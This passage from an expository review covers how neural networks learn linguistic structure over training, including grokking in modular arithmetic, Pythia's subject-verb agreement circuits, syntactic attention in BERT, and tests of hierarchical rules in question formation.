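With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the number of items in the category multiplied by the number of properties they share must exceed 1,265. A category of 40 items with 40 shared properties meets this threshold, with a product of 1,600, but one of 35 items with 35 shared properties falls short at 1,225.

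The theory assumes small starting weights and inputs with little correlation between them. It predicts the order of learning seen in an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. But a linear network cannot perform computations that depend on context, or assign items to roles in an event. To choose between "is" and "are", for example, a model has to use the rest of the sentence to identify which noun is the subject. The theory explains the order in which categories form, but it doesn't explain how a network could learn such a computation.

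### From word frequency to longer contexts

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) moved from the linear theory towards language models. They trained a transformer with a single attention head on 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", to predict the third word from the first two.

The transformer first learned from the word just before the answer. After "can" it predicted "grow" more than "sing", whatever the animal or plant was. It began to use "robin" only later. Information about "can" reaches the output through two weight matrices, while information about "robin" passes through four, including two in the attention head. The longer route's slow start fits the linear theory, in which a signal that passes through several small weights grows slowly at first. The task was easier than English in one respect,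 because it never included a second noun to confuse with the first. Attention could therefore stay evenly divided between the two words, as it was at the start.

Full-sized language models also begin with the simplest statistics. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots of models taken during training. The models included Pythia, a family of open transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and models built on Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that are not standard transformers. The team compared the probabilities each model assigned to tens of thousands of words, in natural sentences that did not occur in the training data, with probabilities from simple word counts.

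The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then counts of two-word sequences, then counts of longer ones, up to the five-word sequences the team tested. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, most of all in the larger models. The pattern barely depended on the random starting weights. It was also similar across architectures, though the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens.

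Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and the similarity of its meaning to the context. Together these explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, at an early peak when frequency dominates the predictions. This share then fell sharply, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below 50%, even in the largest models.

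The 2% to 50% of a model's behaviour that five-word counts leave unexplained is a poor measure of how much grammar it has learned. The counts already include much local grammar, because "the keys are" is more common than "the keys is", and the unexplained part also includes factual knowledge and the topic of the text. A rule that matters at one word in 50 also hardly affects an average over all words, however well the model has learned it. It is more telling that the fit fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, at the stage when they were beginning to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. This suggests that they had added something more complex to the word counts, but targeted tests are needed to find out whether it was grammar.

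### When generalisation comes long after memorisation

In these examples a network improves on new inputs as it learns, but a network can also fit its training data long before it generalises. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking and usually study it with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical run of grokking as the baseline for a method of speeding it up. A small transformer trained on division modulo 97 answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands more steps, then rose quickly, reaching 99% at about step 79,000.

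Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After training, the network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations. For the problem a + b, the logit of each candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

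cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and wrong answers that come close for one value do worse for others. Interventions confirmed that the network relies on this method. When the team removed the directions corresponding to these five values from the activity of its neurons, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. When they removed everything except those directions, the loss halved.

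Once they knew the method, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network by measuring how well each snapshot did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them.

| Passes through the data | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, without help from the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Training performance came to depend on the five frequencies, while loss on new pairs stayed high |
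| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrank sharply and loss on new pairs suddenly fell |

So the network had gradually built the general method before it could answer new problems. Its memorised answers still interfered, and accuracy jumped only as those answers disappeared.

But why would the network replace memorised answers that already fit the training data? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

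total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

Even with perfect accuracy, the network can lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. This takes larger logits and usually larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favours whichever circuit, or set of cooperating units, produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a circuit for rotation handles a new pair without extra weight. The network memorises first only because it learns to do that faster. The penalty adds some of the pressure towards compact solutions that the cross-entropy loss lacks.

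This account led to new predictions. If memorising requires larger weights with each added example, there should be a critical amount of data below which it requires smaller weights than generalising. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and trained it further on a much smaller part of the data. Its accuracy on new problems collapsed, as predicted. Near the critical amount, a network trained from scratch generalised late and only partly, reaching 83% accuracy on new problems. These results are strong evidence for the account in networks trained with weight decay.

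Grokking doesn't always need weight decay, however. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking on modular arithmetic in a two-layer network with no weight decay, while its weights were growing. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction.

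Kumar and colleagues propose a different mechanism. A network with large outputs or large starting weights can fit its training data while hardly changing its hidden features, which is called lazy training. It then behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits the training examples but fails on new ones. The small remaining training error still produces gradients, which slowly change the features until the network generalises. The team lengthened the delay before generalisation by scaling up the network's output and removed it by scaling the output down, including in the transformer design that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

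More recent experiments also link grokking to shrinking weights. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs showed a clear delay between memorising and generalising, and in all 14 the weights were smaller overall when the network generalised than when it memorised. The runs whose weights shrank faster also grokked sooner. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks with different activation functions grokked at similar weight sizes. In both papers weight decay drove the shrinkage, so neither can show that shrinkage is necessary. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and less sharply. Weight decay therefore seems to be a common and powerful cause of grokking, but not the only one.

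Both accounts explain why training could eventually reach a general solution, but not why that solution takes the form of rotations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent a solution does not mean that training will find it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies as a kind of lottery among the random starting weights. The formula for the linear network shows why a head start can matter. A pattern of strength 1 is half-learned at time 2.30 if it starts at 0.01, and at time 3.45 if it starts at 0.001.

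Grokking also depends on having little data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, loss on training and test problems fell together. Language models see most of their text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. A long delay on modular arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of how long a model needs to learn English. However, small transformers that train repeatedly on the same sentences can also generalise a grammatical rule late.

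## What grammar do language models learn, and when?

Most research on grammar in language models concerns agreement between a subject and its verb. English speakers say "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", even though the noun next to the verb is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Linguists call a noun an attractor when it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does here. Attractors sometimes cause people to make mistakes too.

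### Tests on recurrent networks

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs, recurrent networks that retain information for longer than Elman's did. They used explicit labels to train one network to predict from the words before a verb whether the verb was singular or plural. It made errors on 0.83% of test sentences from Wikipedia, and on 17.6% of those with four attractors. A network of the same size trained only to predict the next word made errors on 6.78% of the sentences and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Even a Google model with about a billion weights chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks do not learn agreement from next-word prediction alone.

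They also showed why an overall score isn't very informative. Networks that saw only the nouns in each sentence still got about 95% of the verbs right, because most subjects are close to their verbs, with no other noun in between. We can tell whether a network identifies the subject or relies on a shortcut only by testing it on sentences with attractors.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached the opposite conclusion about next-word prediction after a more careful search for good LSTM settings. They also replaced every content word in their test sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, so that meaning could not help the network. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", for example, a network could otherwise choose "bark" because dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. With the replacements,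 "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the last verb must still agree with "it".

| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense sentences | 5-gram model, original | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 61.7% |
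| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 73.5% | 56.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The LSTMs stayed well above that on nonsense sentences, so they had learned something about grammatical number that applies even to word combinations no one had ever written. But they scored 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original sentences, so the particular words mattered too. The English figures come from only 41 original sentences and their nonsense variants. Across 68 LSTMs for each language, those that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on agreement, as we would expect if agreement helps prediction.

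Other researchers looked inside networks for the structure of whole sentences. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it modifies. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "keys" is one link from "rattle", while "cabinet" is two links away although it stands right beside it. The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019) is a matrix B that turns distances between word vectors h into distances in the tree:

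‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The researcher fits B on sentences with known trees, applies it to new sentences, and joins the closest words to recover a tree. This worked much better on the internal activity of trained models such as ELMo and BERT than on word vectors that ignore context. Manning and colleagues (2020) cited this result and attention heads that follow grammatical relations as evidence that prediction alone produces syntactic structure. Like other probes, this one does not show whether the model uses the information.

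### How a circuit for agreement forms and shrinks

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a model uses a representation of grammatical number. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they intervened on snapshots taken throughout the training of Pythia models, covering one run of the 1-billion-weight model and ten runs of the 410-million-weight model with different random seeds.

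The test sentences come in pairs that begin like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", but with nouns for people, as in "The guard near the doctors". A pair counts as correct only if the model prefers the singular verb after the singular subject and the plural verb after the plural one. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the singular would score zero.

At steps 256 and 512, the models chose the singular almost every time, so none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%). By the end of training, at step 143,000, their median had fallen to 91.7%. The larger model fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period, and its final errors all involved attractors. Yao and colleagues have no firm explanation for the decline.

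To find the parts of the network responsible, they measured how strongly a model prefers the right verb:

G = average of ln [p(verb that fits the original sentence) / p(verb that fits its partner)]

For Pythia-1B at the end of training, G is 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. If the model reads the partner sentence instead, G is −3.48. Two interventions then test a component, such as an attention head or a group of neurons:

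necessity = (G_original − G_averaged) / G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_partner)

G_averaged is the preference when the component's activity is replaced by its average over many sentences, which removes information about the particular subject. G_swapped is the preference when the component has the activity it would have had on the partner sentence. For one head in layer 13 of Pythia-1B, averaging lowered G from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48 = 67%. Swapping the activity of this head alone reversed the model's average preference, moving G to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 68%.

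The team used a gradient-based score to rank all the neurons active at the subject, then estimated how many of the top-ranked ones were needed to reach 50% on both measures. Pythia-1B has about 131,000 such neurons and Pythia-410M about 98,000. The table leaves out two of the ten smaller runs, whose loss jumped suddenly.

| Step | Neurons needed in Pythia-1B | Leading head in Pythia-1B (lower of its two scores) | Neurons needed in eight runs of Pythia-410M: median (range) |
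|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 (49%) | 473 (345–766) |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 (51%) | 154 (90–319) |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 (43%) | 51 (29–311) |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 (41%) | 20 (14–178) |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 (55%) | 16 (9–58) |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 (67%) | 14 (6–58) |

The models' behaviour changed little after step 2,000, but the mechanism behind it kept changing for tens of thousands of steps, mostly by losing neurons rather than adding new ones. For example, all 21 neurons that Pythia-1B needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 it had needed at step 8,000. Two of the eight stable runs, however, needed more neurons at the end than at step 50,000.

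The attention heads also changed. In Pythia-1B, neurons that had sent their signal through layer 15 later sent it through layer 13. The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller runs, and no run ended with the same top three heads it had at step 2,000.

The two unstable runs show that the data do not determine which neurons a model uses to make verbs agree. One run needed 12 neurons at step 50,000. After a jump in the loss, it ended up needing 30, none of them from the original 12. The other run lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, relearned it, and ended up needing 255 neurons, only one of them from its earlier 35.

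Yao and colleagues then searched for the smallest circuit that still accounts for most of the effect in the finished Pythia-1B. They arrived at 18 neurons and one head, which together have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns. One in layer 5 has an average activity of 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that are not nouns. The singular is thus the default, marked by the absence of a signal.
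2. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the signal from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Its output there has 256 dimensions, but a single one accounts for its whole effect on agreement.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb's probability. Three favour the form that agrees with the subject, and the other five oppose it.

The team built the circuit from sentences like "The guard near the doctors" and also tested it on others. When a clause such as "that the doctor liked" followed the subject, the circuit's necessity was 76% and its sufficiency was 80%. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, they were 73% and 82%. The circuit also worked for new subjects and verbs. Many different plural subjects affect the verb through the same few neurons and one direction of activity, which is good evidence of an abstraction in the sense used here.

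The circuit is weaker evidence for a rule about subjects. The ten neurons respond to a plural noun even when only "The" comes before it, so they detect plural nouns, and a plural attractor would probably activate them too. The attention head must then pick out the subject's signal, which is the part of agreement that depends on sentence structure, and the 18 neurons do not explain how it does so. The circuit also failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". A general rule of agreement would still work with the adverb there, so this circuit may depend on the verb directly following a noun.

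The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement, as Yao and colleagues stress. They chose some of its neurons by hand, and a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They suggest that the large early circuit provides a scaffold for the smaller one, and compare the change to grokking, where a compact solution also replaces an earlier one. They did not test what causes the change.

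### Phrases the model has read and phrases it has not

A model could pass many agreement tests by storing phrases such as "the students perform". In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) compared phrases that occurred in the training text with phrases that did not. They trained transformers with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, and tested them every 100 steps. The test sentences came from BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of English minimal pairs.

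For each pair, they extracted the shortest stretch of words that contains the error and the context needed to recognise it. From "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", they took "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text. They then recorded when the model first reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and when it first did so on the rest. The table gives the delay between the two for the 60-million-weight model, which they trained three times.

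| Grammatical point | Example (correct / incorrect) | Delay in steps | Runs with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, verb changed | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, noun changed | The students perform / The student perform | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms | The mushroom went bad / The mushroom gone bad | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
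| "There" as subject | There is soon to be / There is willing to be | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

One run in the third row never reached 80% on the unexposed pairs, so it has no delay value. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order.

To check whether an arbitrary division of the sentences would produce such delays, the team split each set at random 1,000 times, keeping the two groups the same size as before. The team counted a delay as significant if fewer than 5% of the random splits produced one at least as long. In most runs, hardly any of the random splits did.

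Muckatira and colleagues chose the five grammatical points by looking for sets in which they could measure a delay, which excluded points that the model learned almost at once or never learned well. Only six of the 67 sets met their criteria, and they dropped one of those, another test of determiners and nouns, because it showed no delay in any run. The five points are therefore not a fair sample of English grammar, and the study shows that such delays occur but not how common they are.

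The random divisions also match the groups only in size. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words than those that don't, and a model learns more about common words early on. That difference, rather than memory of the phrases, may explain part of the delay. A pair could also count as exposed even if its phrase first occurred after the model had reached 80%, or if only the ungrammatical phrase occurred.

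Whatever causes the delay, memorized phrases cannot explain accuracy above 80% on phrases absent from the text. The model must combine what it has learned about "Paula" and "references" from other sentences. This abstraction is modest, since the words that must agree are mostly adjacent and have no attractor between them. A model could succeed by learning which words are singular and which forms follow them, without identifying subjects.

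The improvement also appears in the log-probabilities, which do not depend on the 80% threshold. On the determiner test, the average difference in log-probability between the good and bad sentences rose from −1.87 at step 100 to +0.23 at step 500 and +3.12 at step 2,000. Over the same period the training loss fell smoothly from 7.59 to 4.00, so it did not show when the model learned each point of grammar.

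In the 60-million-weight model, a few attention heads changed most. On the determiner test, one head's attention from the noun to the determiner rose by about 0.8, out of a total of 1 for each word. On the other tests, the largest changes were in different heads.

The team also looked for a direction in the model's final layer that separates good sentences from bad ones. They computed it from the exposed pairs and tested it on the others. It worked increasingly well for determiners and for subject-verb pairs that differ in the verb, but stayed near chance for subject-verb pairs that differ in the noun. There is therefore no sign yet that one representation serves both tests of subject-verb agreement, though the results could differ simply because the tests change different words.

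These times are hard to compare with Pythia's because the models were trained on different amounts of text per step, about 100,000 tokens for Muckatira and colleagues' models and about 2 million for Pythia. The small models therefore made most of their progress on unexposed phrases within about 100 million tokens. Pythia mastered agreement across an attractor somewhere between 1 and 4 billion tokens, which is early in its training but far more language than a child hears.

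### A sudden change in BERT's attention

In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, a researcher who studies training, points out that removing part of a finished network can mislead researchers, because the rest of the network may have adapted to that part without needing it in principle. In image classifiers, for example, some neurons respond almost exclusively to one class, such as cats, and seem essential. Yet networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing such neurons. Saphra argues that if a structure produces an ability, the two should appear together during training.

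*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to BERT, a masked language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT predicts the verb in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend mainly to the object, "nests". The team measured this specialisation by checking how often the heads' strongest attention links match the links in a dependency tree.

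In all three training runs, the match rose abruptly as the loss began a steep drop that lasted from about 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling, BERT's scores on BLiMP began to rise sharply. The jumps also appeared with measures that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

The order of events suggests a cause but does not establish one. The team therefore trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

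total loss = loss on hidden words + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages attention to grammatical relations, and a negative λ encourages it. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention encouraged | 2.39 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
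| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging syntactic attention in BERT lowered its grammar score by seven points. It also raised the loss, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because encouraging syntactic attention raised the loss even more without lowering the score. So BERT seems to use this kind of attention to learn some of its grammar.

When syntactic attention was discouraged, models still kept, on average, 17 of the 24 percentage points that ordinary models score above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong for the average score. They acknowledge that BERT eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned through syntactic attention. More syntactic attention did not help either, and among ordinary runs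 with different seeds, those with more of it were not better at grammar.

The timing of the interference also mattered. Briefly discouraging syntactic attention at the start made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. When the penalty lasted longer, syntactic attention never rose abruptly. Meanwhile, at around step 6,000, the models had begun to improve in another way, and lifting the penalty during that change gave the worst results. What a network learns first can therefore affect which grammatical structure it learns later, even when the data stay the same.

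### Artificial grammars

Nobody can list all the rules of English, so it is hard to tell whether a model learns them one at a time or together. Researchers can tell with artificial languages, because they know all the rules. Many experiments use context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces a symbol with a sequence of words and other symbols. One rule might turn "sentence" into "noun phrase, verb phrase", and further rules expand those two symbols into words. Everything that one symbol can expand into, such as all the possible noun phrases, forms a subgrammar.

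Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, proved that the excess loss on a whole language is a sum of contributions from its subgrammars. If a model handles each subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs, the sum is simple:

excess loss on the language = Σᵢ pᵢ × excess loss on subgrammar i

Here pᵢ is how often subgrammar i occurs. If three subgrammars make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the strings and have excess losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 bits, the total is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.11 bits.

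Errors on a rule increase a model's loss more when the rule can apply inside itself. Suppose that a symbol S becomes "x" with probability p and "(S and S)" otherwise. Each expansion then produces 2(1 − p) new copies of S on average. If a single expansion contributes C to the excess loss, the total is C/(2p − 1), which is 1.25C when p is 0.9 and 5C when p is 0.6. The total is larger than C because the model makes the same kind of error at every level.

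The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each training step includes a correction for every subgrammar in the batch. In experiments, small transformers improved on all the subgrammars at the same time instead of mastering the simple ones first. The theorem alone does not guarantee this. To derive it, Schulz and colleagues also assume that a correction for one subgrammar never makes another worse, and they have not yet tested whether their transformers meet that condition. They also cite a study by Cagnetta and Wyart in which networks learned in stages, though those networks predicted only the last token of each string and the grammars had no recursion.

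A model can learn every part of a grammar without learning its rules in full. Schulz and colleagues trained a transformer on nested parentheses and compared its predictions with the true probabilities. The error stayed low when they lengthened the preceding text with completed parentheses, but it grew as they nested the parentheses more deeply, even though the correct probabilities for the next token were the same in every case. A fully general rule would work at any depth, but this network had learned one that worked at the depths common in its training data.

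Some abilities can still appear suddenly when they depend on a grammar that a network has already learned. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) built a language with grammatical rules and with restrictions on which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. It had 900 nouns for people and things and 18,000 properties they could have. A transformer learned to produce sentences, to unscramble them, and to write sentences containing given words. Its performance on the narrower tasks began to rise suddenly once it had learned the grammar and the restrictions. Every batch contained newly generated sentences, so a switch from memorised examples to general rules is unlikely to explain the sudden rise. In BERT, too, a general structure formed shortly before scores on specific grammatical tests improved.

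What a network has to predict also affects whether different levels of language develop together. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports on six models trained on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, without any text. The models learned to predict hidden stretches of audio, and the study tracked nine kinds of structure in their activity, from speech sounds and syllables to parts of speech and dependency trees. These followed different courses during training, partly depending on how far each is removed from the sound itself. They developed more in parallel in models that predicted categories derived from an earlier model's internal activity than in models with targets closer to the raw sound. The study did not test whether the models use this information.

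### Rare constructions

Rare constructions are a harder test than agreement, because a model has few examples to learn from and gains little by getting them right. A well-known case is the parasitic gap. In "Which article did you file without reading?", the phrase "which article" is the object of both "file" and "reading", so each verb has a gap after it where its object would normally go. Linguists call the second gap parasitic because it depends on the first. If a pronoun fills the first gap, as in "Which article did you file it without reading?", the sentence becomes unacceptable.

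In a sentence with a parasitic gap, the relation holds between two empty places, so no word directly marks it. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and the largest version of Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. The 80 sets of sentences, in English and Norwegian, covered parasitic gaps and two other constructions. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones for all the English parasitic gaps. For sentences like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", where one phrase is the object of two coordinated verbs, GPT-4 matched 83% of the expected ratings in English and 29% in Norwegian.

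Johnsen takes the results as support for the view that models can learn syntactic structure from text alone, but they are weak evidence that the models learned an abstract rule. When describing the method, Johnsen counts a sentence as ungrammatical if a pronoun fills only the parasitic gap, as in "Which article did you file without reading it?". But when discussing the results, Johnsen says such sentences should generally be acceptable, and most English speakers would agree. It is therefore unclear what a perfect score means.

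Some of the test sentences for question formation are also too easy. The incorrect version of "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" begins with "Had" and keeps "will" later on. A model could reject it because "had" and "will" do not fit together, without identifying which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were also probably trained on linguistics texts that discuss these constructions, and the ratings they give when prompted may draw on those discussions.

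The island results of Yang and colleagues are firmer evidence about less common constructions, because they come from testing models on minimal pairs after training on text with no direct examples. Those models still made many errors.

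## What decides between a grammatical rule and a surface shortcut?

A model can pass many grammar tests with a wrong rule that usually gives the right answer, such as making each verb agree with the nearest noun. To find out what leads a network to learn the real rule instead, researchers train it on sentences that fit both rules and test it on sentences that fit only one. The most common task is turning statements into yes-or-no questions, which comes from the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

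| | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| Test, hierarchical rule | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Test, linear rule | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary. In the training sentence, "does" is both, so either rule produces the correct question. In the test sentence, the two rules move different words. The score is the percentage of test questions that begin with the main clause's auxiliary, so a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. Because both rules fit all the training questions, the score depends on the network's inductive bias,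 which is whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than others that fit equally well.

### Recurrent networks and trees

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained more than 3,500 networks to find out which architectures are biased towards the hierarchical rule. Each network had an encoder that read the statement and a decoder that wrote the question. The team varied the recurrent unit, which updates the hidden activity after each word, and the type of attention, which lets the decoder look back at the statement. In a second task, the networks changed verbs from past to present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "swim".

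The table gives the median percentage of hierarchical answers over 100 random starts. A GRU is a recurrent unit similar to an LSTM.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| LSTM, with or without attention | 1–5% | 0–4% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets in the text marking its structure | 35% | 0% |
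| Tree-based network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based network, incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |

Details that have no obvious connection to grammar changed the results on questions. For example, a GRU keeps its hidden values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Adding a limit to the LSTM with position-based attention raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from a GRU with the same attention lowered its score from 78% to 54%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, which would favour a rule based on position. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, depending on their random starting weights.

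Only the tree-based network chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks. None of the networks that read words in sequence did, so their success on questions does not show a general preference for hierarchy. The tree-based network combines words in the order given by a syntax tree, and the researchers supplied the correct tree for every sentence. This built-in structure did not force the result, because the same kind of network learned the linear rule perfectly when the training questions clearly supported it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that people's preference for hierarchical rules may require syntactic structure in the learner itself.

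*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) tested a less explicit aid. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested clauses because a network can store the main clause, process the clause inside it, and then return to the main clause. Some networks with stacks clearly favored the hierarchical rule on questions without being given any trees.

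### Training long after the sentences fit

Ordinary transformers have no trees or stacks, and early studies found that they followed the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) suspected that those studies had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth.

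Accuracy on familiar types of sentence soon peaked, but accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules kept rising long afterwards. The team called this structural grokking. At the best depth, stopping training when accuracy on familiar sentences peaked would have given an average score a little under 40% on such questions, compared with a little under 90% by the end of training. Most seeds eventually passed 80% at intermediate depths, but the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did.

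These transformers could handle new sentences of familiar types early in training and later moved from one general rule to another, whereas the networks that grokked modular arithmetic began by memorising answers. The mechanism may also differ. The transformers' weights grew at every depth, whether or not the models generalised, so shrinking weights cannot explain the result.

Murty and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call tree-structuredness. It measures how closely a network that combines words along a tree can reproduce the transformer's computation, and it was highest at the depth that generalised best. But this is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why training would move a model away from a linear rule that already fits every training question.

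### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed another difference between the studies. The earlier ones had trained networks to write the question when given the statement, whereas Murty and colleagues had trained language models to predict every word, including those of the statement. Take "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question. With punctuation and a marker between them, the two sentences have 21 tokens, and the question begins at the twelfth:

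language-modelling loss = −Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens), for i = 1 to 21

sequence-to-sequence loss = the same sum, for i = 12 to 21

The team compared five training objectives on up to five tasks, with five seeds each. Nearly all the models got close to 100% on familiar sentences, but only those trained on language modelling generalised well on every task. On English questions, their generalisation accuracy averaged 76%, with some seeds at 100% and others much lower. Models trained on the sequence-to-sequence objective usually failed to generalise even after 300,000 steps, so training for longer is not enough by itself.

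The training objective also changed the result for recurrent networks. A two-layer GRU learned the hierarchical rule for forming questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence loss. McCoy and colleagues' sequential networks therefore failed partly because of what they were trained to predict, so their failure is weaker evidence that a learner needs built-in tree structure.

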